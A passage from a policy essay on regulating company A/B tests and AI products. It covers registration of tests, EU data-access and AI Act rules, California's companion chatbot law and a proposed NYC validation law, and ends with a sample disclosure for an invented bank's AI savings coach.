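Registration may also have reduced the number of doubtful successes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when researchers began registering such trials, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 on, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, including the treatments being tested, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

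US law requires sponsors to post the results of many clinical trials within a year of completion, but DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors met the deadline for 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted results at all for 64%. The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. Registering a plan doesn't guarantee researchers follow it, either. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that, on average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and added about five outcomes each without saying they were new.

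A registry for A/B tests would therefore need someone to compare published claims with the registered plans, and a penalty that regulators actually use.

#### Which A/B tests to register

Clinical trials take years to organize, but a technology company can start an A/B test in minutes. Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 a year, by the estimate cited earlier. If registering each one took two hours, the company would need more than 100 full-time employees to do it. Most of the entries would concern things like the color of a menu, and few people would read them.

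A workable rule could require full registration when a test meets any of these conditions:

- The company may later cite the result in public.
- It measures beliefs, mood, health or compulsive use.
- It deliberately includes children.
- It changes how an AI product tries to influence people and will reach more than 100,000 of them.

If 1% of Microsoft's tests qualified, registration would take about 2,000 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. For the other tests, the company could publish annual totals for each product, giving the number of tests and how many produced a gain, a loss or no clear change. Readers could then allow for the winner's curse without learning what each test was about.

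If a company could cite only registered tests, it would have to register any test that might produce a result worth citing, because it can't know in advance which results it will want to advertise. Readers who saw one announced success could then look up the other entries for the same product.

Companies with secret projects could register sealed plans. Software can turn a document into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single word. The company would publish the hash before the test and the plan afterwards, and anyone could check that they match. This works only if the public can see how many plans remain sealed. Otherwise, a company could seal twenty different plans and publish only the one that fit the results.

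### Ethics approval and registration through journals

Journals could adopt some of these rules without new legislation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require approval by an independent ethics board before publishing any technology research on human subjects. Journals routinely waive this requirement for companies, even for experiments meant to change emotions or voting, but academics must still meet it.

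They also suggest combining ethics approval with study registration, which would show what proportion of the studies companies attempt are never published. This would work only if companies sought approval for every study before they knew the result. If a company applied only after deciding to write a paper, the record would again contain mostly successes.

Their other proposals concern hidden ties to industry. Journals would ask authors, reviewers and editors about past funding, collaborations and special access to data, and keep the answers in a database that other journals could check. Authors who failed to disclose a tie could face mandatory retraction, and reviewers could lose their role. Editors would also ask whether company staff had a "first look" at the results.

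Retraction seems too harsh for an honest oversight that didn't affect the findings, and a correction would usually be enough. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute most omissions to lax habits rather than deceit. They also warn against treating preregistration as the only mark of good research, because independent researchers often have to reanalyze existing data. Journals should therefore require registration for new experiments without downgrading careful studies of existing data.

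Journals have no power over a company that doesn't want to publish. Drug companies need doctors to trust their trials and regulators to approve their products, but a technology company can announce a result to investors without submitting a paper to anyone.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a way to examine a company's data themselves, which lets them ask different questions. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

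A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the application and then sends the company a request. The researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to protect the data and promise to publish the results free of charge. The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU (such as harm to elections, public health, children or consumer protection) or what companies do to reduce them.

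The company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to answer it.

The Commission's detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025. They require companies to publish an overview of the data they hold, and they allow sensitive data to stay in a secure environment where researchers can analyze it without removing records. Examples in the rules of data that researchers can request include the results of A/B tests of new features. A researcher could therefore request the results of European tests of Amazon's shopping assistant, because the Commission has designated Amazon's store and consumer protection is one of the listed risks. The application would have to explain how the assistant might harm consumers, not just express interest in a sales claim.

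Enforcement began with the same article's simpler duty to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Companies that resist sharing public data will probably resist sharing private experiments even more.

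The data that companies release may also be incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that the problems of Social Science One, where Facebook's data left out many users, may recur under the European law. A regulator could reduce this risk by having an auditor compare a sample of the released records with those in the company's own systems.

#### Whether the act reaches chatbots

The act's categories don't fit chatbots well. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information from users and spreads it to the public, but most chatbot conversations are private. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duty to share data begins only after the Commission designates a service, and designating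 the search feature might not cover conversations that involve no search.

The act can also apply to a chatbot through the platform it is built into. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X had assessed the risks of adding its chatbot, Grok. Researchers therefore have a clearer route to data on how a chatbot influences people if the chatbot is part of a large social network than if it has its own app.

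### Audits and reports on AI models

The EU's rules for AI address manipulation more directly, but they focus on assessing a model's capabilities before its release. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

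That chapter applies to the most capable models and lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The code describes this as strategically distorting the behavior or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. Developers must test for the risk, decide in advance how much of it is acceptable, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before releasing the model. They should normally bring in independent evaluators. From August 2026, the AI Act lets the Commission enforce the underlying duties.

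Most of this information goes to the regulator. Under the code, developers publish only summaries, and only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also defines manipulation much more narrowly than influence in general. If an A/B test showed that an assistant led shoppers to buy 5% more, that would hardly count as a strategic distortion of a population's behavior, so the developer would have no duty under this part of the code to report the test.

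California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots. As signed in October 2025, the law requires operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on those procedures and on how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The office will publish data from the reports.

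The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose an operator makes 5,000 referrals one year and 10,000 the next, while its users grow from 1 million to 3 million. The rate has fallen from 5 per thousand users to 3.3. That could happen because users are less distressed or because the software misses more users in distress. The law doesn't require a randomized comparison or a figure for the number of users, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing it. The reports will therefore show whether operators have a safety procedure, but not how their chatbots affect people's moods.

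New York City is considering outside checks on a wider range of AI products. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face 10 proposed NYC AI bills* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft law that would ban selling or deploying an AI model in the city until a third party had validated it. Each violation would cost up to $25,000. The validator would examine accuracy, safety, data sources and unequal effects on different groups, among other things, but the list doesn't include influence on users. The developer could choose and pay the validator, who would have to disclose any financial interest in the model or the developer.

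Disclosure alone doesn't remove a validator's incentive to please the client. A stronger rule would have the city assign validators from an approved list and collect their fee from the developer. Auditors of influence claims would also need to see the list of all related tests.

### Objections and ways to meet them

Companies' concern about trade secrets is strongest when a test reveals how a product works or what the company plans to do next. Delaying release would address much of this concern, because a year-old test of a ranking change is less useful to a competitor. But companies replace chatbots so quickly that a year-old result may apply to a product nobody uses anymore. A rule could allow a year's delay for ordinary tests and 60 days for results about health or children. Companies could submit tests of spam and fraud defenses to a regulator that would keep them permanently confidential,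 which would answer American Action Forum's objection.

Privacy is a reason to restrict individual records, but seldom a reason to withhold averages for groups of thousands. Published summaries could leave out any subgroup with fewer than, say, 100 people. Researchers who need individual records could use a secure data room, where staff check each result for identifying details before releasing it.

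A size threshold limits the burden on small companies, but it also gives companies a way to avoid reporting. Under Minnesota's rule, a platform could test the same change on twenty groups of 900 Minnesotans and argue that each test was too small to report, even though 18,000 people took part. Counting all tests of the same change together would prevent this.

A harder objection to answer is that companies will run fewer experiments or avoid recording what they find. Any duty that applies only to companies that test gives them a reason not to, and some Meta employees say that lawyers already discouraged research that might reveal harm. One answer is to make the duty depend on the product instead of the experiment. A company that launched an AI feature to more than a million people would have to state publicly whether it had run a randomized test. To protect early pilots, the rules could also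 let companies file results confidentially and require publication only if they launched the feature or made a claim about it.

Even with confidential filing, courts can still order a company to hand over its documents, so its lawyers may remain cautious. Confidential filing also doesn't settle the constitutional question in the United States. The Ninth Circuit upheld the block on California's assessments of harm to children, even though they would have gone to the attorney general on request rather than to the public. A rule that required companies to report group sizes and measured outcomes, and left it to others to give opinions about harm, would probably be easier to defend.

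### A model disclosure

Much of what readers need would fit on one page. The example below is for an invented bank, which wants to advertise that its app's AI savings coach "helps customers save more".

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Our AI coach helps customers save more" |
| Related tests | Seven randomized tests of the coach in the past year. This was the largest. Of the other six, one found a gain in savings transfers, four found no clear change and one found a fall. |
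| Registration | Public plan dated February 16, 2026, two weeks before the test. No changes to the main measure or length. |
| Sample | Adult customers in the US with a checking and a savings account. Nobody excluded after assignment. |
| Assignment | Random, by customer, with a planned 50/50 split. 100,070 people offered the coach and 99,930 not offered it. 18% of the first group opened it. Results cover everyone assigned. |
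| Duration | 12 weeks, March 2 to May 24, 2026 |
| Main measure | Made at least one transfer into savings: 27.0% with the coach, 25.0% without. Difference 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 2.4), a lift of 8%. |
| Other planned measures | Average savings balance at 12 weeks: $3 higher with the coach (95% interval $9 lower to $15 higher). Went overdrawn: 4.3% with the coach, 4.0% without (difference 0.3 points, 95% interval 0.1 to 0.5). |
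| Change over time | Gain in the share making a transfer: 1.9 points in the first four weeks, 0.6 in the last four |
| Product version | Coach instructed to suggest a transfer after each payday. Full instructions filed with the regulator. |
| Concurrent changes | The bank raised its savings rate for both groups on April 6. Only the group offered the coach received an email about the higher rate. |
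| Funding | The bank paid for the test. The coach's supplier saw the results before publication. |
| Who checked it | An outside auditor, paid by the bank, repeated the analysis from the original records and confirmed the number of related tests. |

The test is large and well run, but it doesn't support the claim. Customers offered the coach were more likely to move money into savings at least once, yet their balances were not clearly higher, and slightly more of them went overdrawn. Some may have followed the coach's advice and then run short before the next payday. The email could also explain part of the increase in transfers, because the control group didn't receive one.

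The bank could accurately advertise that "customers who were offered our coach and emailed about our higher savings rate were 8% more likely to move money into savings at least once in 12 weeks". To claim that the coach helps people save more, it would need a test showing higher balances.
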